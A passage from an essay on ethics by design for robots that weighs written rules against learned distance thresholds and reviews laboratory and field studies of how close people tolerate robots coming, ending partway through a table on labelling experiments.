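*Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018) gives ethics by design two aims: to enable a machine to reason about the ethics of its decisions, and to guarantee that its behaviour stays within given moral bounds. A distance rule serves only the second aim, since a robot following it doesn't reason about why crowding people is bad. The advantage of a written rule is that people can do things with it that they cannot do with a trained network.

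When a rule is written down, people can argue about it. A nurse who has never seen the robot's code can read the rule about not coming too close, notice that its only exception is for handovers, and object that it makes no provision for emergencies. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, criticize most current designs for compressing a machine's goals and its norms into one opaque function from situations to actions, which they call the "flattening problem". One consequence is that the people affected by a decision have no clear point at which to challenge it.

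People can also check a written rule before anyone meets the robot. Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026) write in *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* that rules remain central in safety-critical systems because they make behaviour observable at runtime and open to formal verification. Dignum and colleagues argue that society will want some kind of certification for machines, because we presume that a person is a moral agent until we learn otherwise but don't presume this of a machine. They see the general rules that guide the machine as the natural thing to certify, though they concede that nobody agrees on what the proof should look like.

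Finally, a written rule helps to establish who is accountable for what. Dignum and colleagues insist that accountability stays with the humans who design, program, customise, deploy or use a machine, and the people who wrote a clause in a rule can be identified. The system then learns only the distances that nobody could list in advance.

All of these advantages apply more to the wording than to the number. Anyone can read *d(c)* if it is a basic distance plus ten adjustments, but if it is a neural network, readers can't see how it sets the distance and have to trust it. A proof that the robot never comes closer than *d(c)* is just as valid when *d(c)* is far too small. It is also harder to say who is responsible for 1.13 m than for the handover exception. It could be the engineer who chose 90% coverage, the laboratory that recruited the ten volunteers, or the manager who bought the robot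 for a ward full of people unlike those volunteers. Dignum and colleagues want a system's decisions to be traceable to its data and to the people involved. For a threshold, that would mean recording the coverage level, who chose it and where the examples came from.

### The argument from "is" to "ought"

A more ambitious defence of written principles starts from the observation, which goes back to David Hume, that facts alone do not tell anyone what to do. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, apply it to machines that learn values from data. Their argument has seven steps:

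1. A machine that learns from data about people learns from descriptive statements: what people do, say or prefer. "Many people find deception to be unethical" is descriptive too, because it reports an opinion.
2. No valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion.
3. So data about people cannot, by themselves, justify an ethical principle.
4. The extra premise "machines ought to have our values" would close the logical gap, but it needs a justification of its own, and no fact provides one.
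5. Learning only from good people does not help either, because someone needs a standard for who is good, and taking that standard from more data of the same kind would be circular.
6. So the principles need an independent justification, from ethical theory.
7. Whether a principle permits a particular action still depends on facts, and machine learning can help to establish those.

The word "relevantly" in step 2 excludes valid inferences whose premises don't support the ethical part of the conclusion. For example, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) point out in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that "few people tell the truth" entails "either not everyone is truthful, or deception is ethical". The premise gives no reason to think deception is ethical. Once such inferences are excluded, few philosophers would object to step 2, although Kim and colleagues acknowledge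 disputes about how robust the principle is.

Some practical evidence supports step 4. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users and was soon repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks. A closer case to the robot in the corridor is a robotic wheelchair that learned to move among pedestrians by watching them. It learned to keep right, as they did. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostled people if it had been used on a crowded New York street. The researchers who trained the wheelchair had already made an ethical choice when they picked a place where people behaved well.

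However, fitting a threshold requires only a narrow moral premise, not the assumption that machines should copy us in everything. One such premise is that a robot ought to leave people the room they want unless there is a stronger reason to approach. Together with facts about how much room people want, this premise yields a normative conclusion without any fallacy. The argument therefore does not rule out learning the number, provided that someone states and defends the moral premise that connects the data to the rule.

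Step 5 also raises a problem for Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's own position. They cite studies in which professional ethicists' judgements about cases were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else's. If philosophers are unreliable about cases, it is not obvious why we should trust them about principles. Kim and colleagues answer that their principles rest on the logic of acting for reasons, not on intuition. But they say they do not try to prove that this tradition is superior, so although they give good reasons for wanting independent principles, their reasons for adopting these particular ones are much weaker.

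### Principles that generate empirical questions

The method that Kim and colleagues propose turns each principle into a statement that evidence can confirm or refute, which they call a test proposition. They begin with an action plan, which consists of an action *A* and the reasons *C* that are supposed to justify it. Their generalisation principle asks whether the reasons would survive if everyone who had them acted on them. An agent *a* may carry out the plan only if

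*◇ₐ P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))*.

Here *P* means "it is physically possible that" and *◇ₐ* means "*a* can rationally believe that". The arrow means that an agent treats *C* as justifying *A*. In words, *a* must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while *a*'s reasons still apply and *a* still acts on them.

Suppose an ambulance uses its siren and lights whenever they would make the trip faster, emergency or not. If every ambulance did this, other drivers might stop giving way. The siren would then no longer save time, and the plan would fail the test. The test comes from ethics, but finding out whether drivers would stop giving way takes research on drivers. A hospital robot that beeps whenever beeping would clear its path might fail in the same way, because staff would learn to ignore the noise.

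Popular opinion can be one of the relevant facts. In some places, drivers pull into traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere, doing so is dangerous because other drivers don't expect it. A survey of what drivers consider acceptable is therefore evidence about the likely consequences, which count under a second principle that tells the agent to maximise utility. In this example, people's moral views matter because they predict behaviour, whether or not those views are correct.

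A third principle, respect for autonomy, gives a plausible result for emergencies. Kim and colleagues describe a rescuer who pulls someone back from the kerb, out of the way of an oncoming car. The rescuer uses force but does not violate the person's autonomy, because the person planned to cross if no car was coming. By the same reasoning, a robot that brings a defibrillator to a collapsed patient does not go against the patient's wish to be left alone, if that wish was meant for ordinary circumstances.

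The autonomy test does not set a minimum distance, because it requires only that two plans could possibly both succeed. In another example, it permits a driver to brake for a pedestrian even though the car behind might crash, because that car could possibly avoid crashing, "even if this is improbable". A robot that sped past a patient five centimetres away would also pass the test, since the patient might be able to carry on undisturbed. A minimum distance has to come from the utility principle, so someone must decide how bad crowding is compared with delay.

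Hooker defended the method again in a position paper for *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), edited by Nerode and Liu. Critics often ask how fixed principles can cope with exceptions. Hooker replies that principles are used to assess an action together with its reasons, which already include any special circumstances. This is a fair answer for exceptions that somebody has thought of, but it does not help with unforeseen cases, because nobody has written those circumstances into the plan.

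### Whether "too close" is a factual or a moral term

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested a plan much like the hybrid approach, in which explicit ethical rules constrain what a machine learns from observation. Kim and colleagues object that if the machine learns norms within those constraints, it is again deriving "ought" from "is", and if it learns only facts, it cannot turn them into obligations. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) grants that mixing installed principles with learned norms may be a practical way to teach a machine, but denies that the mixture amounts to genuine ethical reasoning. It therefore matters whether "too close" is a factual term or an ethical one.

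"Too close" has a factual paraphrase, "closer than this person is comfortable with", and a moral one, "closer than the robot ought to come". In an ordinary corridor the two usually agree, but they can differ. A delirious patient may want no robot within five metres, yet a robot carrying the one drug that will help ought to approach. The robot also ought to keep its heavy arm away from a fascinated visitor who is comfortable with it swinging ten centimetres from their face. We can know everything about someone's comfort and still sensibly ask whether the robot was too close, so the term in the rule is a moral one.

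The work can still be divided despite this, but setting the threshold now involves moral choices as well as facts. How much room each person wants is a fact, while what the distance is supposed to protect, whose reactions count and how many people may be disturbed are moral choices. As with the ten stopping distances, learning can supply the list, but people have to set the ratio of harms.

Kim and colleagues would go further, because they take utility to be what an agent is rationally committed to valuing, not what people generally value. On that view, even asking patients how they weigh crowding against delay would not settle the ratio. This seems too strict for a harm like crowding, because how bad it is depends largely on how people feel about it. Patients' answers are therefore among the best evidence available, though not conclusive.

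Labels have the same problem, because an annotator who marks a pass as "too close" has already combined comfort, danger and good manners in proportions that nobody recorded. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that someone who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or a wish to influence the system, and that no amount of further behavioural data resolves this ambiguity. That claim combines the question of why people choose as they do with the question of how the robot should respond. A volunteer who lets the robot come to 45 cm may be relaxed or just too polite to stop it. A heart monitor or a private interview could help to tell which, but no measurement can show whether the robot should take advantage of politeness.

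### Whether ethics consists in applying rules

*Do androids dream of being good people?* rejects reducing ethics to rules, whether programmers write them or machines learn them. It argues that both approaches lead to mechanical behaviour according to a code. Its main target is the Moral Machine, a website on which millions of people chose whom a driverless car should hit. It argues that a formula learned from such answers is justified only by its agreement with the people who gave them. If researchers leave sadists out of the survey, they are applying an ethical standard before they have any data, which is the circularity in step 5 above. The paper's most fundamental objection is that a rule treats a person as an instance of a case, or a "vector of numbers", when each person is unique. The threshold *d(c)* is open to this objection, since its input may include a list of the person's features.

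The paper itself answers much of this objection. It accepts that robots may learn to do the right thing and calls this important, but denies that this is all there is to an ethical life. The hybrid approach is concerned only with conduct, so a patient whom the robot never crowds has no grounds to complain that it lacks a conscience. The rest of the objection is a practical warning that no list of features will capture everything that matters about a particular patient. This is a good reason to let people overrule the number, for instance by making the robot back off whenever someone says "stop".

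*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a different reason for giving up on explicit rules. Most of our values are implicit, it argues, so we cannot formulate them accurately enough to program them. This is plausible for distance, since few people could say how much room they need, though they notice at once when someone stands too near. But this supports learning the distance from people's reactions, not dropping the rule, because we can know that crowding people is wrong without being able to say in centimetres where crowding begins.

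A subtler objection accepts rules but holds that applying them takes judgement. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that even a clear principle may leave open which features of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle and how much it weighs against others. Writing more principles does not solve this, because someone has to apply those too. The objection is correct, and it still holds after a threshold is fitted, because someone must decide whether a handover has begun. But it only refutes the view that rules work without judgement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a judge who starts from the rules, then looks for patterns in the precedents, and balances competing interests when neither settles the case. Razeghi does not propose abandoning principles, and asks for records of why one consideration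 prevailed, like the reasons in a judge's opinion, so that others can review the decision.

### Moral choices that nobody votes on

If the threshold contains moral choices, a hospital's ethics committee could spend a month on the wording of the rule and leave the most important decision to whoever sets the coverage level. There is evidence that something similar happens with language models. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied the annotators who compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a model, but a published list of principles often doesn't determine which answer is better. Suppose a tired user asks why they have trouble concentrating, and the principles are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce anxiety. Depending on which principle takes priority, the best answer may list frightening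 diagnoses, send the user to a doctor or tell them to relax.

Buyl and colleagues measured this freedom in two datasets of human comparisons about safety and found that annotators had too much of it and often used it arbitrarily. Razeghi notes that annotators disagreed even when the principles all favored the same response. Widely used models also ranked principles differently from the people in the datasets. A judge has similar freedom, but precedents develop slowly and other courts can correct them, whereas a model can repeat an annotator's unexplained preference across millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", in which a list of principles gives a false impression of ethical compliance.

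Their data concern text, not distances, and the comparison favours the threshold. A ward can meet to discuss whether the robot should respect the limits of five patients in ten or nine in ten, given that nine will make deliveries slower, but nobody can discuss a hundred thousand pairwise choices that way. The objection is a strong argument against hiding the coverage level, but not against having a written rule, since annotators without one have even more discretion. The objection is harder to answer when there are a thousand contexts, because a committee will not debate a thousand distances. It could still choose a single coverage level for all of them.

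A vote would make the choice public, but the choice could still be wrong. In 2018, Kim and colleagues noted that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837 voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. In a hospital, staff who have worked beside robots for years might outvote patients who are afraid of the robots.

### Rules with the wrong structure

Learning good parameters cannot fix a rule that leaves out something essential. Suppose the robot approaches 80 patients, stopping half a metre from each. Forty had waved it over and were glad to see it, while the other forty had not and were alarmed. A rule based only on distance must treat all 80 alike, so any value of *d* gets 40 of them wrong. These errors would show if someone labelled the approaches, but the rule would appear to fit perfectly if all 80 were entered as good demonstrations.

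The obvious remedy, rewriting the rule, can take a lot of work. Rehan and colleagues note that in the large expert systems of early AI, a small change could force revisions across many connected rules, and the experts who maintained them became a bottleneck. They propose that a language model draft the rules and that a logic program check them. The model breaks a goal such as "respond correctly to a sudden obstacle on the road" into candidate conditions, merges those that overlap and translates the result into logic. Software then looks for contradictions and breaches of safety requirements. These checks can miss mistakes made in merging. In the paper's own example, the model combines "driver maintains control of the vehicle" and "driver is aware of surrounding traffic" into one condition, although a driver can do one without the other. The combined condition is consistent, so a test for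 contradictions would not flag it, but a later step that tests whether each condition is necessary for the goal can no longer examine the two separately.

### GRACE: learning the structure and keeping it readable

GRACE, a design Jahn and colleagues presented in January 2026, also lets the rules change, but it learns them from corrections. It splits an agent into three parts. The Moral Module determines which types of action are permissible, such as "protect this information". The Decision-Making Module, which can be almost any kind of AI system, picks the concrete action that best serves its goal within those limits. The Guard blocks that action if it does not belong to a permitted type. After a wrong action, a Moral Advisor outside the agent, who may be a person or a committee, states what the agent should have done and why.

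The worked example is an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules: protect private information and, with higher priority, follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the Moral Module applies the privacy rule and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above every rule that applied in the criticised case, here only the privacy rule.

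GRACE learns new rules and the priorities between them, and keeps both in a form that people can read and dispute. This is nearly the reverse of fitting a threshold, where people fix the rule's structure and use data to set one of its terms. If a robot carrying a defibrillator stayed two metres away from a collapsed patient, a single correction from an advisor could add the missing exception. But GRACE assumes that the agent can recognise when harm is "foreseeable" or information is "private", just as the curtain rule assumes that the robot can recognise high distress. It could learn that emergencies override the distance rule without learning anything more about what the right distance is.

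The example also shows a weakness. The patient next sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The new rule requires a report, the older rule requires the assistant to respect the wish, and neither has priority. The Moral Module therefore permits both actions and leaves the hardest moral question in the example to the Decision-Making Module, which exists to pursue the agent's goals. This result depends on the order of the cases. If the advisor had corrected the assistant on the second message first, the new rule would have outranked both of the others and the assistant would have had to report the danger. A further correction could repair this, but only after another patient had been at risk. Two prototypes exist, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues still plan to measure how reliably the full system follows its norms, how much performance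 it loses and how well it takes advice from real people.

### Whether a model with good judgement needs the rule

In 2018, Dignum and colleagues argued for general rules partly because machines at the time could not make complex ethical decisions case by case. Developers now rely on models to make such decisions. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules. They compare Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom we trust to work without rigid checklists. They also worry that training a model on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations even when this does not serve the person, may lead it to treat covering itself as more important than helping. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that an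 approach based on judgement should, in principle, hold up better as circumstances and norms change.

For the robot, the objection is that if a model can determine from the patient, the cup and the doorway whether a particular approach is welcome, it doesn't need a distance in metres, and following one will sometimes make its behaviour worse. However, Askell and Carlsmith also write that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. The document keeps a few absolute prohibitions for these reasons, and it recommends rules especially where errors would be very serious or where judgement may not be robust enough.

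For a robot near people, these considerations support two different limits. Hitting a patient with a metal arm is a severe error, so a fixed minimum distance for a moving arm makes sense however capable the model is. Standing a little too near someone's bed is a mild error, and what counts as too near depends on many details, so judgement is more useful there. Predictability still matters in mild cases, because a person walking towards a robot needs to know where it will stop. A robot that chose a different distance each time could unnerve people in a corridor, even if each distance was an excellent choice.

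A written rule with a fitted threshold also helps people check whether the model judges well, by giving them independent answers to compare with the model's. Agreement with people on test cases is not enough, because a model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Where the rule and the model disagree, either the rule lacks an exception or the model has made a mistake, and people can look at those cases first.

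## Laboratory studies of when people find a robot too close

The ten stopping distances in the earlier example were fictional, but researchers have been collecting real ones for about two decades. Their experiments help show how much the minimum distance *d(c)* has to change with the context. The results also depend on where the researchers measure from and what they ask people to do.

### Hall's zones and the stopping procedure

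Much of this work goes back to *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), in which the anthropologist Edward T. Hall divided the distances between people into four zones. Intimate distance ends at about 0.45 m, personal distance at 1.2 m and social distance at 3.6 m, and anything farther is public. Hall based these boundaries on what people can sense and do. In the intimate zone they feel the warmth of the other person's body, and personal distance ends roughly where two people with outstretched arms can no longer touch fingers.

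Hall based his zones on observing and interviewing healthy middle-class adults, mostly from the north-eastern United States. He called the zones "only a first approximation" and warned that they did not represent even Americans in general. Engineers still use his distances. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *FRESHR-GSI*, propose a safety index for mobile robots that is 0 if the robot would stop 0.46 m from a person and 1 if it would stop 3.7 m away. A robot standing still at 1.2 m scores (1.2 − 0.46)/(3.7 − 0.46), or 0.23. Users can change both constants, but the suggested values base a measure of physical danger on how some Americans spaced themselves in company.

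To measure distances for robots directly, researchers often have people stop an approaching robot, as in the earlier example. *Personal Space Intrusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* calls this the stop distance technique. In a common variant, the person walks towards the robot instead. Either way, the person controls how close the two get, which a patient in a corridor usually can't do.

Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, reviewed this literature and pooled its results. The meta-analysis covered 27 studies, according to Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados (2026) in *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots*. Gender, the robot's general type of appearance, and whether the person or the robot approached all had small or inconsistent effects. This was partly because the studies used such different methods.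 Some also reported their results so sparsely that Leichtmann and Nitsch had to email for data or estimate values from the published figures. So an engineer can't look up a standard correction for, say, a humanoid robot. A single experiment that puts the same people through every condition is more likely to isolate what changes the distance they find too close.

### The CALM experiment

In *CALM*, a conference paper posted in September 2026, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) report an experiment very close to the running example. They seated 41 people, one at a time, and had a humanoid robot walk straight towards each of them from 3.5 m away. The robot was 1.18 m tall and moved at 0.4 m/s, much slower than a person normally walks. Participants pressed a mouse button when the robot was as close as they found comfortable.

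Each person did this eight times in random order, with four robot arm postures and two rooms. Both rooms were 5 m long, but one was 2.5 m wide and the other 5 m. The participants came from a university community and were just under 25 years old on average. Twenty-seven had never dealt with a physical robot.

| Robot's arms | Reach in front of the torso | Mean stop, narrow room | Mean stop, wide room | 80% coverage limit |
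|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging down | 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 0.88 m |
| Bent | 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 1.18 m |
| Partly extended | 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 1.26 m |
| Straight out | 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 1.47 m |

People stopped the robot further away when its arms pointed straight at them than when the arms hung down, by 36 cm in the narrow room and 31 cm in the wide one. The last column gives the minimum distance that would be far enough for 80% of people, with the stops from both rooms combined. Choosing 80% means treating an intrusion as four times as bad as a needless stop, by the calculation given earlier.

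Some of the posture effect comes from how Gao and colleagues measured distance, which was from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. When the robot has its arms out, its hands are 45 cm nearer to the person than the distance given in the table. Subtracting each posture's reach from its 80% limit leaves 88, 93, 91 and 102 cm, which reduces the spread between postures from 59 cm to 14 cm. If the rule used the distance from the foremost part of the robot, a single threshold would nearly work for all four postures.

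Straightening the robot's arms raised the mean stopping distance by 31 to 36 cm. The increase should have been the full 45 cm if people cared only about the gap in front of the nearest part of the robot. On average, then, they let the hands come 9 to 14 cm closer than they had let the chest come. Gao and colleagues point out that their design cannot show whether participants were watching the torso, the nearest point or the robot as a whole.

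Stopping delay also affects the measurements, because the camera recorded where the robot came to rest, not where it was when the person decided to stop it. At 0.4 m/s, half a second between the decision and the standstill would bring the robot 20 cm closer. Unless participants pressed early to allow for this, the recorded distances are shorter than the ones they objected to, and a threshold fitted to them will let the robot come too close.

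Of the 41 participants, 39 said afterwards that distance had influenced them, 35 mentioned the robot's speed, and 29 mentioned the sound of its approach. The experiment used one robot at one speed, so it provides no data on how the limit changes with the robot or its speed.

### One clearance for every posture

Gao and colleagues then calculated what a robot would do under these limits. In their main example, the robot starts 3.5 m from a person, with its arms straight out, and has to move to within 1.10 m of the person.

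Suppose the engineers give the robot one fixed clearance of 0.88 m, the right limit for lowered arms. With its arms out, the robot goes directly to 1.10 m from a person, which the rule allows. At that distance there is an estimated 36% chance that the person would intervene, instead of the 20% the engineers meant to allow. This wrong permission can stay hidden for a long time, because anyone who checks the robot's log against the rule will find no violations.

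A robot that uses the limit for its actual posture stops at 1.47 m, 37 cm short of the goal. If it may also move its arms, it can stop there, lower them, and continue to 1.10 m, where the estimated chance of intervention is 8%. Gao and colleagues repeated the calculation for 17 goals between 0.80 and 1.60 m. The robot that kept its arms in place reached three of them, and the robot that could lower its arms reached ten. Five of the second robot's seven failures were due to the researchers' planner settings rather than people's limits. The planner penalized arm movement, so it lowered the arms only if this brought the robot more than 26 cm closer to its goal.

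These figures are calculated from the stopping data. No participant watched the robot fold its arms at 1.47 m and start walking again, which might reassure people or unnerve them. The 20% ceiling also applies to each moment, not to the whole approach. About 20% of people would have objected by 1.47 m, and some or all of the 8% who would object at 1.10 m with the arms down might be different people. The share who object at some point could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 28%.

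### When comfort and stopping disagree

After each approach, participants answered five questions about it on seven-point scales, and Gao and colleagues averaged the answers into a comfort score. People were less comfortable in the narrow room, but there was no detectable difference in where they stopped the robot. Averaged over the four postures, they stopped it at 76 cm in the narrow room and 80 cm in the wide one. Afterwards, 36 of the 41 participants said they had felt more constrained by the robot's closeness in the narrow room. Participants' pupils were also wider there, which can be a sign of arousal or effort.

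A threshold fitted to the stops would be the same for both rooms, but one fitted to the comfort scores would make the robot keep further away in the narrow room, or perhaps wait outside. Whoever chooses the measure therefore decides what "too close" means, even if the rule's wording stays the same.

The comfort result is weaker than it sounds, because ratings differed by only about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale between the rooms. One of the five questions asked how constrained people felt by the space, and a smaller room lowers that score almost by definition. A drop of three quarters of a point on that question alone would produce the whole difference.

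In *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues (2022) had a mobile manufacturing robot approach 72 people in a corridor whose size they varied, with and without a memory task to occupy the participants. Neither corridor size nor the task had a significant direct effect on the distance people wanted. But participants felt more aroused and less in control in smaller corridors, and these feelings were associated with wanting more distance. The researchers concluded that robots should keep further away from workers in stressful surroundings. This seems sensible, but it rests on an indirect statistical effect of corridor size through those feelings, and they recommended testing more extreme conditions.

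In the CALM data, comfort also varied with the robot's arm posture, even though participants chose where the robot stopped and were told to choose the edge of comfort. They rated their comfort at about 3.0 when its arms were straight and more than 4.1 when its arms were lowered, although the robot with straight arms stood over 30 cm further away. If distance were all that mattered, the ratings should have been about equal. Backing off does not seem to make up for a threatening posture, so raising *d* may be the wrong fix when the robot could lower its arms. Gao and colleagues propose that a planner handle three things separately: physical safety as a fixed limit, the risk that a person intervenes as a second limit, and discomfort as a cost to weigh against other costs.

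### Estimating comfort from the eyes

If people put up with discomfort without pressing the button, a robot might still be able to detect it. In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with eye tracking. Their 19 participants sat on a high chair opposite Ameca, a humanoid robot 1.87 m tall with silicone skin on its face and hands. Ameca stayed in one place and used a language model to make small talk about hobbies, travel and films. Each person talked with it for three minutes at 2 m, then at 1.5 m, 1 m and 0.5 m, and filled in a comfort questionnaire after each conversation.

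The average ratings were 8.32 out of 10 at 2 m, 7.71 at 1.5 m, 7.74 at 1 m and 7.64 at 0.5 m. Distance had a significant effect overall, but no two distances differed significantly after Kushina and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The last metre made surprisingly little difference. One possible reason is that everyone started far away and moved closer, so they may have been getting used to Ameca just as it was becoming intrusive.

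To train a program on the eye data, the researchers had to divide the ratings into "comfortable" and "not comfortable", and they put the cut-off at 8. An earlier study of conversations between people, which they used as their model, had counted only the top rating of 10 as comfortable. The researchers therefore had to choose a second threshold, for the ratings, before the program could learn anything about distance. By their standard, a person who rates every distance 7 is never comfortable.

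The best program was a decision tree, which sorts recordings by a series of yes-or-no tests, and it relied most on the smallest pupil diameter in each recording. It was right 67% of the time on people whose data were not used to train it. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that were correct) and recall (the share of positive cases it found), was 0.73. The precision and recall that Kushina and colleagues report imply that 49 of 76 recordings had the same label. A program that always gave this label would be right 64% of the time, nearly as often as the decision tree, and would have a higher F1 score of 0.78.

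The tree had some predictive value, because it also correctly classified 17 of the 27 recordings with the other label, all of which the trivial program would miss. But a robot that relied on the tree would misjudge about one conversation in three. The participants also wore an eye-tracking headset, which few patients would agree to wear for a delivery robot.

### Differences between people and between robots

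How close is too close may depend more on the seated person than on the robot's posture. The standard errors in the CALM study, about 7.5 cm for each mean, imply that individual stopping distances had a standard deviation of nearly half a metre, which is larger than the effect of straightening the arms. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) describes earlier experiments which found that timid and nervous people wanted more room and proactive people wanted less.

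A robot's manner can affect how close people come to it as much as its reach does. In *Come Closer* (2023), people approached a robot receptionist that behaved like either an introvert or an extrovert. On average, they came within 0.99 m of the introvert and 1.36 m of the extrovert. The difference disappeared for people who did not interact with the robot, so applying one personality-based limit to everyone would be wrong for passers-by.

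The evidence on size is mixed. *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction* gives the usual distance from a humanoid 1.21 m tall as 50 to 100 cm, and the mean stopping distances in the CALM study fall within that range. Kushina and colleagues cite reviews in which people often stayed further from taller or more human-like robots, but the meta-analysis found no consistent effect of appearance. Comparing the two humanoids described above doesn't settle the question, because people were fairly comfortable half a metre from Ameca, which is almost 70 cm taller than the CALM robot, but it was standing still and talking to them instead of walking towards them.

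People also get used to robots. In the experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues, people wanted less distance as they gained experience. Earlier work described in *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* suggests that most of this change happens in the first one or two sessions and that preferences then stay fairly steady. Most of the CALM participants were newcomers, so their limits may be too strict for nurses who have shared a ward with the robot for a month, though they could still be right for a patient who arrived that morning.

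There is more evidence on how culture affects the distance people keep from each other than the distance they keep from robots. Hall reported that people from southern European cultures spaced themselves very differently from his sample, and that Middle Eastern subjects in public places did not share Americans' outrage at a stranger's touch. Kreuz and Roberts, in *Proxemics 101*, warn against both underestimating and overestimating such influences. The CALM participants mostly shared an East Asian background, and Gao and colleagues say there were too few of them to separate the effects of culture, personality and experience with robots. A distance of 0.88 m may therefore not suit a hospital in Naples or Cairo.

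Even for the same person, how close is too close depends on which part of the body the robot is near. Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026), in *SRL Proxemics*, fitted 18 people with a pair of wearable robot arms and had them write their own rules for how the arms could move. Participants wanted tighter control near the head and torso and allowed more freedom further out. A rule based only on distance to the person would treat a gripper 30 cm from the face the same as one 30 cm from the elbow.

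### Walking past, and leaving the laboratory

People rarely sit and watch a robot come straight at them. In most corridors they are walking, and the robot goes past. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 people walk towards a wheeled robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide. Each person met it five times, always at 1.4 m/s or always at 2.8 m/s, and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. They believed the robot was driving itself, but a hidden operator was steering it.

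The average comfort rating was 4.04 for the slower robot and 3.56 for the faster one. Comfort rose steeply as the minimum distance increased to about half a metre, then levelled off. Comfort was most closely related to the shortest projected time to collision, the number of seconds until the two would collide if both carried on as they were. This suggests that seconds might be a better scale than metres for a fast robot. However, a simple predictor of comfort based on distance did better than one based on time, and one that combined all the measurements did best. Unlike in the stopping experiments, people showed no sign of getting used to the robot over the five trials.

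The effect of sideways distance was less clear. Comfort seemed to peak when the robot passed 0.75 to 1 m away and to fall again beyond that, but the relationship was not statistically significant and few passes were that wide. The CALM study tested only frontal approaches. Gao and colleagues set the side and back limits at 67% and 50% of the frontal one, following an older model, and say that these are only for illustration. A robot behind someone may need to keep a greater distance than that. *The Influence of Distance and Lateral Offset of Follow Me Robots* reports that people rated a robot following them as more comfortable and trustworthy when it stayed at social distance than when it came within personal distance.

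Outside the laboratory, people don't press a button when a robot comes too close, but their distance from it can be measured. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues analysed recordings of robots among pedestrians in Lausanne, Austin, Stanford and Seoul, and compared how much room people left around a robot and around each other. The difference was largest in Austin, where the robots moved at about 5.4 km/h. People there left up to 23 cm more around a robot than around a pedestrian when the street was fairly empty, but only 5 cm more when it was crowded. In Lausanne, where the robot's speed varied most, people left about 40 cm more room for each extra metre per second in light and medium crowds, and 20 cm more in dense ones. The recordings come from different places and machines, one of them with a rider on board, so they cannot show that speed alone caused the differences.

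These figures confirm that speed and crowding belong in the context *c*, but they don't show what the threshold in a crowd should be. People who let a robot pass close by on a packed street may not mind, or they may have nowhere else to go. A program that treated every recorded pass as a good demonstration would learn that crowds make people tolerant, and the robot would come closest to people when they were least able to move away. People's movements would not reveal the error, because Wojcikiewicz and colleagues found hardly any difference between how people turned, sped up or slowed down near a robot and near another pedestrian.

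### When the robot has a reason to come close

In the CALM study, the robot approached people for no purpose, and they lost nothing by stopping it early. The distances at which they stopped it therefore show where discomfort begins, but not how much discomfort they would accept from a robot bringing their lunch, let alone whether the robot would be wrong to bring it. They might have let the robot come much closer if they had known that stopping it meant going without lunch.

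Earlier findings in *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* support this, since people let a robot come nearer when they were going to interact with it physically than when it was moving through the same room. They also support the exception for handovers in the running example, but they don't establish how close the robot may come once the exception applies. That distance could well be different for a cup of tea and a pair of scissors. Oechsner and colleagues (2025) write that, as far as they know, nobody had systematically studied how the object in a handover and the distance people want affect each other.

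## Surveys and labelling experiments on what counts as a violation

Someone who stops an approaching robot shows their limit by acting, but much of the data for learning rules comes from onlookers, who answer a question about a picture, a video or a short description. A team that wants to fit "too close" could collect factual labels (is the robot near the person?) or normative ones (is it too close?). Factual labels are cheaper because many existing datasets already contain them, but they lead to a different threshold than normative labels do.

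### The same pictures, two questions

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple rules modelled on real dress codes, meal policies, pet rules and forum guidelines.

| Setting | What people judged | Any one of these breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
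| School meals | Photos of food | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
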